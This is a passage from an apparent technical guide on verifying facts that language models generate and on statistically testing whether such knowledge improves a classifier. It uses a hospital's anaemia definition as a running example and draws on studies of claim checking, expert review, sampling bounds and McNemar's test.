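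Six models then judged the units without being given any evidence. The main score was F1 on false units. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning scored 0.32 on atomic claims and 0.43 on snippets. The other five models scored between 0.24 and 0.34 on atomic claims and between 0.28 and 0.40 on snippets.

Part of this gain may come from the scoring. F1 on false units tends to rise when they are more common, even if the checker is no better at recognising them. About 14% of the snippets were false, compared with 6.5% of the atomic claims in answers to consumers' questions and 10% in answers about clinical cases. But among the three kinds of snippet that combine several claims, the gain was largest for causal and conditional statements. This fits the researchers' explanation, because splitting these statements separates a recommendation from its condition.

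Even the best score, an F1 of 0.43, is low for a safety check. It could mean, for example, that the checker finds 43% of the false snippets and that 43% of the snippets it flags are false. On MedHallu, a medical test in which half the answers are false, GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 with atomic claims and 0.72 with snippets, while a program that called every answer false would score 0.67.

*TriQua* keeps conditions attached to a claim but records them separately. The hospital's statement would become a core claim, "anaemia is haemoglobin below 13 g/dL", with the qualifier "group: women". The checker sees both parts together and marks which one is wrong. On ChatGPT's biographies, its scores correlated closely with human ones (0.89 to 0.91, depending on the checking model). The core claim counts as one unit and so does each qualifier, so a definition with one of its two parts wrong gets half marks. Partial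 credit is reasonable when ranking models, but a definition that applies a threshold to the wrong group is useless in a prompt.

Splitting short texts before checking them may not be worthwhile. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared several ways of checking short claims when the evidence was supplied. With the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and between 81% and 84% for two older methods. With the smaller model, checking whole claims scored 4 points higher than TriQua. On the part of the test drawn from scientific papers, checking whole claims scored 89% with both models, though this part had only 89 claims.

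These scores are much higher than those in *MedSNIP*, mainly because the checker was given the right evidence and did not have to search for it or recall it. A one-sentence definition such as the hospital's can therefore be checked whole against the relevant page of the guideline. Splitting is more useful for a paragraph that covers several subjects.

Even a complete claim can mislead. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for a claim that has local support in a passage but fails because of missing conditions or omitted counter-evidence. "Anaemia in women means haemoglobin below 12 g/dL" is an example if the clinic is at 1,800 metres. The paper's repair is to compare the evidence with the full original claim. This restores context lost in splitting, but it doesn't solve the problem here because the original claim doesn't include altitude.

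### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

A checker without documents must rely on its own memory, which may contain the error it is supposed to find. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own biographies without documents, it estimated that 90% of the facts were supported, but the true figure was 58%. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65%. Most of its remaining mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

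The best automated estimate, which combined a small Llama model with a statistical check, was within half a point of the human score for ChatGPT. An estimate for a whole collection of texts can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. ChatGPT with Wikipedia estimated the overall score less accurately than the Llama combination but judged individual facts better, which matters more when checking a single threshold.

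Asking the model for its evidence doesn't replace a search. In one set-up in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a model judges a health claim from its knowledge of the medical literature and then writes a summary of the evidence. The summary also comes from the model's own knowledge, so it may repeat the error in the claim. A citation is also weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In the biographies from Perplexity, a chat service that searches the web, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

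A search may find nothing relevant to a claim, so a checker needs a verdict for that case. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* uses "supported", "contradicted" and "unaddressed". *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking medical answers, also has "partially supported", which would suit a threshold that is right for most women but doesn't account for pregnancy. A person should review unaddressed claims, because treating them all as false would remove many true statements about poorly documented subjects, and treating them all as true would let invented ones through.

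Iqbal and colleagues measured how much a GPT-5.4 checker gains by leaving claims undecided. The checker searched the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, for up to five rounds and reported its confidence in each verdict. When it gave a verdict on nearly every snippet in the test answers, its F1 on false snippets was 0.49 from memory and 0.50 with searching. Accepting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 raised F1 to 0.55 but left 39% of the snippets undecided. Searching helped mainly by identifying which snippets needed another check.

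Outdated sources cause a different failure. If WHO changes a threshold, a search may still find ten textbooks with the old value and one guideline with the new one. A checker that counts supporting passages will then confirm the old value. Searching only the current edition avoids this, provided someone confirms which edition is current. Choosing the newest page doesn't always work, since a recent blog post can repeat an old threshold.

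### What the text leaves out

Each check described so far starts from a statement in the text, so it can't detect omissions. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of Mary I of England. All of its statements may be true, but it describes her exclusion from the succession without explaining how she returned to it and became queen. The definition of anaemia without WHO's altitude adjustment has the same weakness.

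SAFE partly addresses this by rewarding texts for containing enough supported facts. The user chooses a target number K, and for a text with S supported facts, recall is

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

SAFE then combines recall with the share of supported facts into an F1 score. With K = 10, a text with four supported facts has a recall of 0.4. But the formula counts all supported facts equally, so ten facts about tiredness, pallor and diet give a recall of 1 even if the text never mentions altitude or pregnancy.

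The user has to start from the source to find a particular omission. The hospital could list the conditions in WHO's guideline (sex, age, pregnancy, altitude and smoking) and look for each one in the generated text. This takes a few minutes for a definition of one page or less. It doesn't work if the source is incomplete or nobody knows which source to use.

### Knowledge bases

A curated knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form that a program can look up directly, but matching a generated statement with the right entry can be difficult. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) compared 76 facts generated by GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a public knowledge base of more than 100 million items, and found matches for only 36.

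Most of the failures came from the checking method rather than from errors by GPT-4.1. The program rejected 26 facts, but a manual check found that 24 of these rejections came from matching the wrong entry. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, so the program rejected Shakespeare as its author. Another 13 facts were missing from Wikidata, and the program could not check one other. Once the researchers corrected the matching errors, 60 of the 62 facts that Wikidata covered were right. Wikidata confirmed none of the nine statements about who influenced whom, because it records few such relations.

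The same problem could affect the hospital if a knowledge base has one entry for anaemia and separate entries for anaemia in pregnancy and in children. A program that picks the wrong entry can reject a correct threshold or confirm a false one. Its log should therefore include the name of the matched entry as well as the verdict.

### Carrying the quality of a fact into the prompt

Checkers often reduce their findings to a decision to keep or delete a statement. In August 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, tested a system that keeps more of this information. Three language models extracted statements from Chinese diabetes guidelines in the form "patients with high uric acid – use with caution – diuretics". Each statement t received a quality score

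Q(t) = 0.3 · SchemaConf(t) + 0.7 · EvidScore(t)

SchemaConf measures whether the statement has a valid form, for example whether it names a drug where the relation requires one. EvidScore is a weighted average of three quantities: how many of the three models extracted the statement (30%), how many guideline passages contained it (20%), and whether a person had accepted it (50%). Statements that nobody had reviewed got half credit for the third quantity. A score of at least 0.85 made a statement "core", a score from 0.70 up to 0.85 made it "extended", and anything lower made it "exploratory".

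When answering a question, the system used these scores to rank statements by quality as well as relevance, and in the prompt it labelled each statement with its level. The prompt included instructions for the answering model to rely mainly on core statements and not to present exploratory ones as definite. The system also kept a link from each statement to its passage in the guideline.

The researchers tested this on 301 questions for which they had listed the required facts in advance. Without retrieval, the answering model left out the required knowledge in 16.3% of answers and contradicted the guideline in 16.3%. With the full system, these rates fell to 5.3% and 2.7%. Two diabetes doctors also rated answers to 100 of the study's questions without knowing which system had produced them. Their ratings averaged 4.21 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.68 with the full system.

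Most of the reduction in omissions came from retrieval itself. Searching the guidelines without quality scores cut omissions to 8.3%, and ranking by quality cut them further to 5.0%. Adding the labels to the prompt lowered contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The test also favoured the system, because the researchers wrote the questions from facts already in its database. One model, GLM-4-Plus, helped extract the facts, wrote the answers and judged most of the results. The doctors' ratings are therefore the more independent evidence.

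When all three parts of EvidScore are in use, a statement that nobody has reviewed can score at most 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.75 = 0.825, which keeps it out of the core level. But if nobody has reviewed any statement in a batch, the system drops the human review part and gives its weight to the others. A statement that all three models extracted can then score 1.0 and become core even though no person has checked it.

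Conditions were also lost in statements from a newer guideline. Experts found 859 wrong statements in a labelled sample of 1,888, and 57 of them stated as a general fact something that the guideline applied only to certain patients or circumstances. These errors were about as common among the wrong statements with the best SchemaConf scores (6.8%) as among those with middling scores (6.3%), because a statement without its condition still has a valid form. Agreement between models did not screen them out either.

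The link to the original passage gives a reader some protection. In one case, it showed that a warning about diuretics advised caution for patients with high uric acid but ruled the drugs out for patients with gout. The study tested answers to questions, so the method's effect on a classifier's labels is unknown. A user could still store the source, its date and the reviewer's name next to each sentence of a definition.

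### Using experts where they matter most

An expert can notice a missing condition that no search would bring up, but has little time. Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, describe a system that tries to choose which claims an expert should see. It links each claim to trusted documents and to other generated texts, and calculates its confidence in the claim from these links. It sends the claim to an expert if

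priority · (1 − confidence) > cost of the review

Suppose a claim has a priority of 0.9, the system's confidence in it is 0.4, and a review costs 0.3 on the same scale. Priority times (1 − confidence) is 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.3, so the expert sees the claim. At a confidence of 0.8, the result would be 0.18, and the system would decide alone. GRACE gives priority to claims that connect many others or that are far from anything already known. For a classifier, a better measure might be the number of items whose classification depends on the claim, which would rank the hospital's threshold above a remark about a rare symptom.

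In September 2026, Yi and colleagues also compared how GPT-4.1 and graduate students in language processing reviewed claims about research papers in that field. On the same 29 claims, GPT-4.1 confirmed 10, rejected 6 and abstained on 13. The students confirmed 11, rejected 17 and abstained on one.

The students were more decisive than the model, but the study had no answer key to show whether they were more accurate. Answers to 48 questions about the papers were equally accurate with either set of decisions. The model's 13 abstentions could be useful for checking elicited knowledge if someone then looks up those claims. If the user instead keeps every claim the model didn't reject, 23 of the 29 claims stay in the text, compared with 12 under the students' decisions.

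GRACE treats confirmed claims as trusted evidence for later ones, so a wrong confirmation can also spread. In a larger automated test, 42 of the 1,741 claims it classed as well grounded were hallucinations. GRACE gives all its trusted documents equal weight, although the researchers acknowledge that real sources go out of date.

Human reviewers don't always agree. In *MedSNIP*, six people with a background in biomedical language processing judged the same 64 snippets, and all six agreed on whether the statement was correct in general for 52 of them. They agreed less on whether it was correct for the particular patient (a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.66 for general correctness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) found no earlier research on experts' performance at every stage of medical claim-checking, so nobody could tell how close an automated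 checker was to the best possible result.

Text that is correct for one patient may be false in general, which matters when a user reuses it. In *MedSNIP*, 124 snippets (4.9%) had different labels for correctness in general and correctness for the patient. Based on the published percentages, about 100 of these were false in general but correct for the patient, and about 20 were the reverse. For example, "Anaemia means haemoglobin below 13 g/dL" would be correct in a note about a man but false as a definition for every patient. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the text will be used for one item or for all of them.

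### How many statements to check

If there are too many statements to read, an expert can check a random sample. Garrido-Merchán and Puente did this with knowledge that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 had generated about 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. They stored it in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, as facts such as written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare). They then compared ten random lines per topic, 250 for each model, with encyclopedias and academic sources.

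Of the 250 lines, 248 were correct for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 249 for GPT-4.1. The researchers tested whether accuracy was above 80%, and both models passed easily. But 80% is a low threshold for elicited knowledge. A model could have passed with about 211 correct lines and 39 false ones. If errors were independent, a ten-statement definition would be entirely correct only 11% of the time at 80% accuracy.

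The high accuracy probably doesn't carry over to specialised fields. The topics included Plato, Franz Kafka and the First World War, which are covered extensively in models' training data. Some lines in the files also only declared something to be a concept or related it to the topic, and such lines are hard to get wrong. In Min and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 80% to 16% on less familiar subjects, so familiarity can make a large difference, at least for a 2023 model.

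A clean sample also proves less than it seems to. If a share p of all statements is false, the probability that n randomly chosen statements contain no error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%. For 60 statements,

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

An expert who checks 60 statements and finds no error can therefore rule out only error rates above about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of statements checked. The table gives the limit for other results.

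| Statements checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 250 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits are valid only if the expert recognises every error and the statements are independent. If the expert misses one in five errors, 60 apparently correct statements are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Errors within one note are often related, so 60 statements from six notes provide less information than one statement from each of 60 notes.

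Class-level knowledge often contains few enough statements to check them all instead of sampling. If the hospital has two labels and ten statements about each, an expert can check all 20 against WHO's guideline, and the result holds for every patient covered by the definitions. Forty product categories with ten statements each come to only 400 statements. A full check also includes the threshold, which a random sample might miss.

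Item-level knowledge for 1,000 patients, with ten statements per note, comes to 10,000 statements. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $4 per text in 2023. At that rate, checking every note would cost $4,000, compared with $8 for two definitions, and doctors would charge more. If an expert instead checks 60 whole notes and finds no error, nearly 50 of the 1,000 could still contain one. Checking a sample helps estimate the error rate but doesn't show which unchecked notes contain errors.

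When notes repeat claims, a program can reduce the checking work by reusing earlier verdicts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, reports that different answers to the same clinical question shared many claims, and that reusing verdicts for claims with the same meaning cut external searches by about 85%. The reduction would probably be smaller for notes about different patients, which share general facts but not personal details. The program must also distinguish claims that differ only in a number, such as 12 and 13 g/dL.

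A safer way to save work is to keep general facts out of the notes. The hospital can put the threshold and its exceptions in one definition, have a doctor check it, and use the notes only for details from each patient's record. A program or a nurse can then compare those details with the record.

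## Testing the knowledge on the classifier before using it

Checking a definition against sources shows whether it is true, but the hospital also needs to know whether it improves the labels. In *Beyond Factuality* (2023), Chen, Deng and colleagues examined how closely truth and usefulness are related. They built CONNER, a set of six automatic measures for text that a model generates before answering a question.

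| Measure | What it captures | How CONNER computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Support from evidence | Compares each sentence with retrieved passages |
| Relevance | Fit with the question | Uses a ranking model trained on Bing search data |
| Coherence | Fluency and logical order | Scores the sentences and the whole paragraph separately |
| Informativeness | How unexpected the text is | Uses the probability that a small language model gives the text |
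| Helpfulness | Effect on the next step | Compares the text with unrelated text |
| Validity | Correctness of the final answer | Compares the answer with a reference answer or with evidence |

High informativeness isn't always good. For a question about the capital of the United States, "Chicago" scores higher than "Washington" because the language model assigns it a lower probability.

### Two of CONNER's formulas

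To score factuality, a program splits the text k into sentences s_1 to s_m and retrieves several passages e_ij for each sentence s_i. A language model trained to judge implication then estimates how likely each passage is to support the sentence:

S_fact = min over i of [ max over j of NLI(s_i, e_ij) ]

NLI stands for natural language inference, the technical name for this task. Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring passage, and the text gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. If three sentences score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, the text scores 0.40. The framework can also use the average or the maximum instead of the minimum. The same model estimates how far the evidence contradicts the text or leaves it unverified.

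Helpfulness depends on how probable the correct answer a becomes once the answering model has read the text. Write L(q, k, a) for −ln P(a | q, k), which is small when the model finds the correct answer to question q likely, and L_random for the average of the same quantity with randomly chosen unrelated texts. Then

S_help = max(0, 1 − L(q, k, a) / L_random)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 with the generated text and 0.1 with unrelated text, the score is 1 − 0.69/2.30 = 0.70. The lowest possible score is 0, so the formula doesn't distinguish useless text from harmful text. When Chen and colleagues removed this lower limit to compare model sizes, the text from the largest FLAN-T5, an open Google model, scored −0.146, which means the answering model did worse with it than with unrelated text.

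### Less factual text, better answers

Chen and colleagues sampled 500 Google search questions from Natural Questions and 500 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics. The model they call ChatGPT was text-davinci-003, a related GPT-3.5 model. They used the open model LLaMA to write the final answers, whatever the source of the text. These are the results on Natural Questions when the generators received no solved examples.

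| Source of the text | Supported | Unverified | Contradicted | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 32.5% |

ChatGPT's text was less factual than the retrieved passages but led to more valid answers. Chen and colleagues say this is because errors in minor details do little harm, while a true passage on the wrong subject can't supply the answer. For a question about who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA's text correctly named Billy Hill but got some less important details wrong, and the final answer was right. FLAN-T5's text wrongly named Irving Berlin, and the final answer repeated the error. For a question about acid rain, the search returned a passage about ice pellets, which led to the answer "icy rain".

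The difference in factuality partly reflects how it was measured. Most of ChatGPT's shortfall was unverified text, and only 2.8% contradicted the evidence. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, which was also the main source of evidence, so they were almost certain to score well. ChatGPT's advantage in valid answers disappeared on the conversations, where its text led to 59.8% valid answers, compared with 61.5% for the retrieved passages.

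Among the generated texts, factuality predicted valid answers only weakly. Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.15 on Natural Questions and 0.24 on the conversations. No other property of the text predicted validity better, and the correlations for relevance were −0.02 and 0.09, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes, but this conclusion fits the contrast between retrieved and generated text better than the differences among generated texts.

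LLaMA's text, like ChatGPT's biographies, was less factual when the topic was obscure or the text was longer. A user who wants a definition of a rare condition should therefore ask for a short one and check it with extra care.

Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT write five texts per question and kept the one with the highest weighted sum of factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Average helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but the share of valid answers rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%, or about four more per 500 questions.

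### Why one false fact can still do great harm

These results can be consistent with the experiments in which a single false sentence made models lose more than half of their right answers. In those experiments, the false sentence always concerned the fact that decided the answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, few of ChatGPT's texts contradicted the evidence, and some of those errors probably concerned minor details. Average results could therefore improve even if every error about a deciding fact did great harm.

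*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has figures for both situations. Its score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A Qwen3.5 model that answered only from the supplied text scored 71.1 with clean text and −66.7 with text that led to the wrong person or thing. Without any text, its score was about 0. If a share x of the texts is misleading in this way and the rest are clean, the average score is

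71.1 · (1 − x) − 66.7 · x

This stays above 0 until x reaches about 52%. With 3% misleading texts, the average is 67, so someone who looked only at the average would see no problem.

The hospital can't count on this dilution because it uses one definition for every patient, while Chen and colleagues' generators wrote a new text for each question. An error in a minor detail that did no harm for one question could also decide how a patient is classified.

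### Five versions of the prompt

The most direct way to find out whether a definition helps is to test it on items with known labels. The classifier labels each item five times, and only the added text changes between runs.

| Added text | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point for counting flips |
| Elicited knowledge | The total effect of adding it |
| Control text of similar length | How much of that effect any text would have |
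| Expert-written knowledge | How much a better text could add |
| Elicited knowledge with one deciding fact made false | How far the classifier follows an error |

For the false version, the hospital could change only the threshold, from 12 to 13 g/dL, and count how many labels change among women whose hemoglobin is between those values. If nearly all of them change, an expert must check the threshold. If none do, the classifier is probably using its own threshold, and the definition may add little.

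The control is necessary because meaningless text can change the results, as WaffleCLIP showed for images. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found the same in language models by placing about 10,000 tokens of invented words before test questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on four tests, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A user who saw that gain after adding a definition would probably credit the definition's content.

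Even when overall accuracy was stable, performance on individual questions changed in both directions. GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 26 points, after the researchers subtracted the random variation they estimated from repeated runs without added text. The hospital can run the bare prompt twice to estimate this variation. Its definition is also much shorter than 10,000 tokens, and shorter texts tended to have smaller effects.

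Researchers sometimes test added knowledge only on items that a model first got wrong, as in one experiment in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025). The experiment compared random facts with facts that the model had used correctly, misapplied or left out. Supplying the misapplied and omitted facts together raised accuracy on those items to 66.2%. But such a test can't show whether added knowledge turns correct answers into wrong ones, because it excludes the items that the model first got right.

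The test also has to use the model that will assign the labels. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured a passage's usefulness as the gain in a model's accuracy when it was given the passage. Each of four open models did best with passages that had proved useful to it, less well with passages chosen by people, and worst with passages chosen for another model. Expert-written text is therefore a sensible choice when several classifiers share one definition.

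Whether added knowledge helps also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) added generated facts to prompts for filling gaps in a knowledge base. F1 rose from 0.148 to 0.151 when the prompt also contained solved examples. It fell to 0.136 when the prompt instead contained the model's earlier wrong attempts. So a definition that helps in a short trial prompt may not help in the longer prompt that the hospital finally uses.

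### Whether a gain exceeds chance

Suppose the hospital tests its definition on 500 labelled records and finds 45 helpful flips and 30 harmful ones. Accuracy rises by (45 − 30)/500, or 3 points. McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. It leaves out the records that both runs got right or both got wrong, and tests whether the flips split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would.

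With h helpful and d harmful flips, the version with continuity correction, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) also uses, is

χ² = (|h − d| − 1)² / (h + d)

The test statistic here is (15 − 1)²/75 = 2.61. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the definition had no effect on accuracy, is about 0.11, so the gain isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. The definition may well help, but 500 records are too few to be sure. The same proportions in 1,000 records would give 90 helpful and 60 harmful flips, with a p-value of about 0.02.

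The formula is an approximation that works poorly with few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it for 25 or more flips and an exact calculation for fewer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method corrects 8 of 20 items and makes 1 worse. The exact p-value is twice the chance of getting at most one head in 9 coin tosses, which is about 0.04.

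A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changes to individual answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for classifying statements under the American law of hearsay. On 49 test statements, the revised prompt corrected 8 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and made 9 of its right answers wrong, so about a third of the answers changed while the number correct fell by one.

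### A gain overall and a loss in one class

The 500 invented records describe 100 women with anaemia and 400 without. Counting the flips separately leads to a different interpretation of the same 3-point gain.

| True class | Records | Correct without the definition | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 100 | 80 | 3 | 18 | 65 |
| No anaemia | 400 | 340 | 42 | 12 | 370 |
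| All | 500 | 420 | 45 | 30 | 435 |

The definition reduces false alarms from 60 to 30 but raises missed cases from 20 to 35. This could happen if the chat model gave 11 g/dL, WHO's cutoff for early pregnancy, as the threshold for all women. The loss among anaemic women is statistically much clearer than the overall gain. The definition corrected 3 of their classifications and made 18 wrong, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0015.

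Macro F1 wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because it rises from 0.78 to 0.79. The drop in recall for anaemia is offset by better precision, as fewer healthy women get that label. The hospital therefore needs to count the flips for each class and judge how bad each error is. If a missed case is w times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit is 30 − 15w, which is positive only if w is below 2. Few doctors would consider a missed case of anaemia less than twice as bad as an unnecessary second blood test.

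When a user tests many classes, some differences will look significant by chance. The Holm correction addresses this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compared classifiers on 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms, the correction raised one p-value from 0.035 to 0.104. With forty product categories, a user may have too few flips in most classes to reach any conclusion.

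### Removing the statement that does the harm

If a definition helps some records and harms others, a single statement in it may be the cause. The hospital can remove one statement at a time, run the classifier again and see which changes in classification disappear. Ten statements require ten more runs, and the results need the same correction for multiple comparisons.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) ran a similar test on codebooks, the documents that political scientists write to define their categories. On news reports about violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook. Removing parts such as the examples or the clarifications generally lowered the score. But the model did better with the label names alone than with the names and one-sentence definitions. So even an accurate definition written by an expert can be unhelpful without the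 rest of the codebook.

If the threshold is false, correcting it is better than deleting it, and checking each claim can supply the right value. Deleting works better for statements that are true but distracting, such as the remark that anaemic people are often tired.

### Adding knowledge only when the classifier is unsure

Extra text can only hurt a classifier that is already confident and correct. The hospital could therefore label each record without the definition first and add the definition only where the classifier is unsure. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) describes one way to measure this uncertainty. The model writes the start of an answer without added text, and a program checks how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words, or how close the probabilities of the two most likely words are. Users of a chat window can instead ask several times and treat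 differing labels as a sign of doubt.

The best evidence from classification comes from *How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, 2026). The added text was similar items with their correct labels, so it was more reliable than elicited knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets, average accuracy was 72.1% with an ordinary prompt, 72.3% when similar items were retrieved for every item, and 78.1% when they were retrieved only for uncertain items. The 78.1% also reflects a better choice of examples in the basic prompt, which gave 73.8% without retrieval.

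Nearly all of the advantage of adding text selectively, rather than to every item, came from one dataset, CB, which tests whether one sentence implies another. Adding text to every item cut accuracy there from 78.6% to 48.2%, while adding it selectively raised accuracy to 82.1%. On the other five datasets, accuracy averaged 77.2% with text added to every item and 77.3% with text added selectively. Selective use mainly prevented one severe failure and halved the number of searches.

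Low confidence is a sign that an answer may be wrong, but not that more text will correct it. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) gave three models successive batches of evidence for difficult questions. On average, a new batch corrected the answer 17.7% of the time and made a correct answer wrong 3.6% of the time. Chhikara points out that these averages don't show whether confidence identifies the questions that benefit. In the experiment with invented words, a model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change (a correlation of 0.21), but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

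A classifier can also be confident and wrong. If it applies an incorrect threshold of 13 g/dL with high confidence, a rule that supplies the definition only when the classifier is uncertain would leave out the correct threshold for the patients who need it.

### Keeping the bare prediction as a second vote

The hospital can instead run the classifier both ways on every record and compare the labels. With two possible labels, every disagreement is a flip, so in the invented example the runs disagree on 75 of 500 records. If a doctor reviews those 75 and labels them all correctly, accuracy rises to 93%. The remaining 35 errors are in records that both runs mislabeled, so comparing the labels doesn't reveal them.

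Without a reviewer, the hospital needs a rule for disagreements, because a majority vote can't settle them with only two runs. It could label a patient anaemic if either run does. This would catch 83 of the 100 cases, compared with 65 with the definition alone, but would raise false alarms from 30 to 72.

*Don't Pick a Winner*, the study with clean and misleading texts, also tested a more flexible rule, which uses a prior probability to weigh the model's own answer against the answer from the text. The rule raised the Qwen3.5 model's overall score from 20.5 to 45.3. The score rose from −66.7 to 17.9 with texts that led to the wrong person or thing, but fell from 71.1 to 64.3 with clean texts. Some of the improvement may come from declining to answer, since the score doesn't penalize abstentions. The study also used questions on which the model's own memory was right about as often as it was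 wrong. The best weight would be different for a classifier with stronger knowledge of the subject.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier with an "unclear" label can leave doubtful items to a person. To judge this option, a user needs to know the classifier's *coverage* (the share of items it labels) and its accuracy on those items. In Chen, Ju and Qi's tests on ACE, a difficult dataset of news events, setting aside the most uncertain 20% of items raised accuracy on the rest from about 51% to 60.9%.

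A classifier that answers only when it is confident can be accurate on the items it labels but leave most items unlabelled. Chhikara adjusted the models' stated confidence to match their actual accuracy and let them answer only when the adjusted confidence was at least 70%. On one set of difficult questions, the accuracy of Mistral Small 4's answers rose from 15.9% to 45.5%. But the model answered only 7.3% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%. On an easier set, GPT-OSS-120B still answered 88.5% of the questions and got 89.0% of those right.

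Telling a model to abstain is less dependable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that small models didn't reliably abstain when researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a strict instruction led models to abstain even when they knew the answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that there is no settled way to turn a language model's probabilities into a decision to abstain. Comparing the labels with and without the definition avoids this problem, because a disagreement between them can trigger a review.

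### When there are few labels

Labelling is often the main expense, and the hospital can reduce it by labelling only the records on which the two prompts disagree. It can run the classifier with and without the definition on 2,000 unlabelled records. If the runs disagree on 15%, a doctor needs to label only 300. Labels for the other 1,700 wouldn't change the difference in accuracy or the result of McNemar's test. This method doesn't show how accurate either prompt is, because both may be wrong on many of the records where they agree.

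Some checks don't need labeled examples. The hospital can adjust the threshold and count how many of the classifier's labels change. Halterman and Keith suggest giving the model a definition copied from its own prompt and asking which label it belongs to. They also suggest shuffling the order of the categories to see whether the model's labels stay the same. All four models they tested, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were sensitive to the order. Failing such tests shows that the classifier isn't using a definition reliably, but passing them doesn't show that the definition is correct.

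The same researchers used some labels to test whether models follow a category's definition or just its name. In one test they swapped the names between definitions, and in another they added a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document mentions an elephant. Both models did poorly, so an expert's careful exclusions would have had little effect on them, although larger current models may follow instructions better.

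A very small labelled set can only detect large effects. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, all in the same direction. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes prompts that seemed 5 to 7 points better on 20 consultations but were no better on 47 others. One of these gains came from 8 wins and 3 losses (p = 0.23). If the hospital has only 20 or 30 labelled records, using the guideline's own wording is safer than choosing between generated definitions by score.

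### Choosing and testing on the same records

Every option above involves a choice, such as which statement to drop or how much uncertainty should trigger the definition. If the hospital makes that choice using its test records and then reports the score on the same records, the score will be too high. The option with the best score often got lucky on those records, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

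Suppose that ten definitions each switch 15% of the labels from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with no real effect on accuracy. On 100 records, the measured gain from one definition has a standard deviation of √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points. If the ten results are independent, the best one will show a gain of about 6 points on average. With 500 records, this false gain is still about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the hospital's 3 points.

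*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared prompts' results on the 8 to 256 items used to choose them with their results on 600 other items, and found about as much inflation as such a noise model predicts. Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on the items used to choose prompts and 5.2 points on new items. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay task, a gain of 20 points on 25 statements shrank to 2 points on the 49 test statements.

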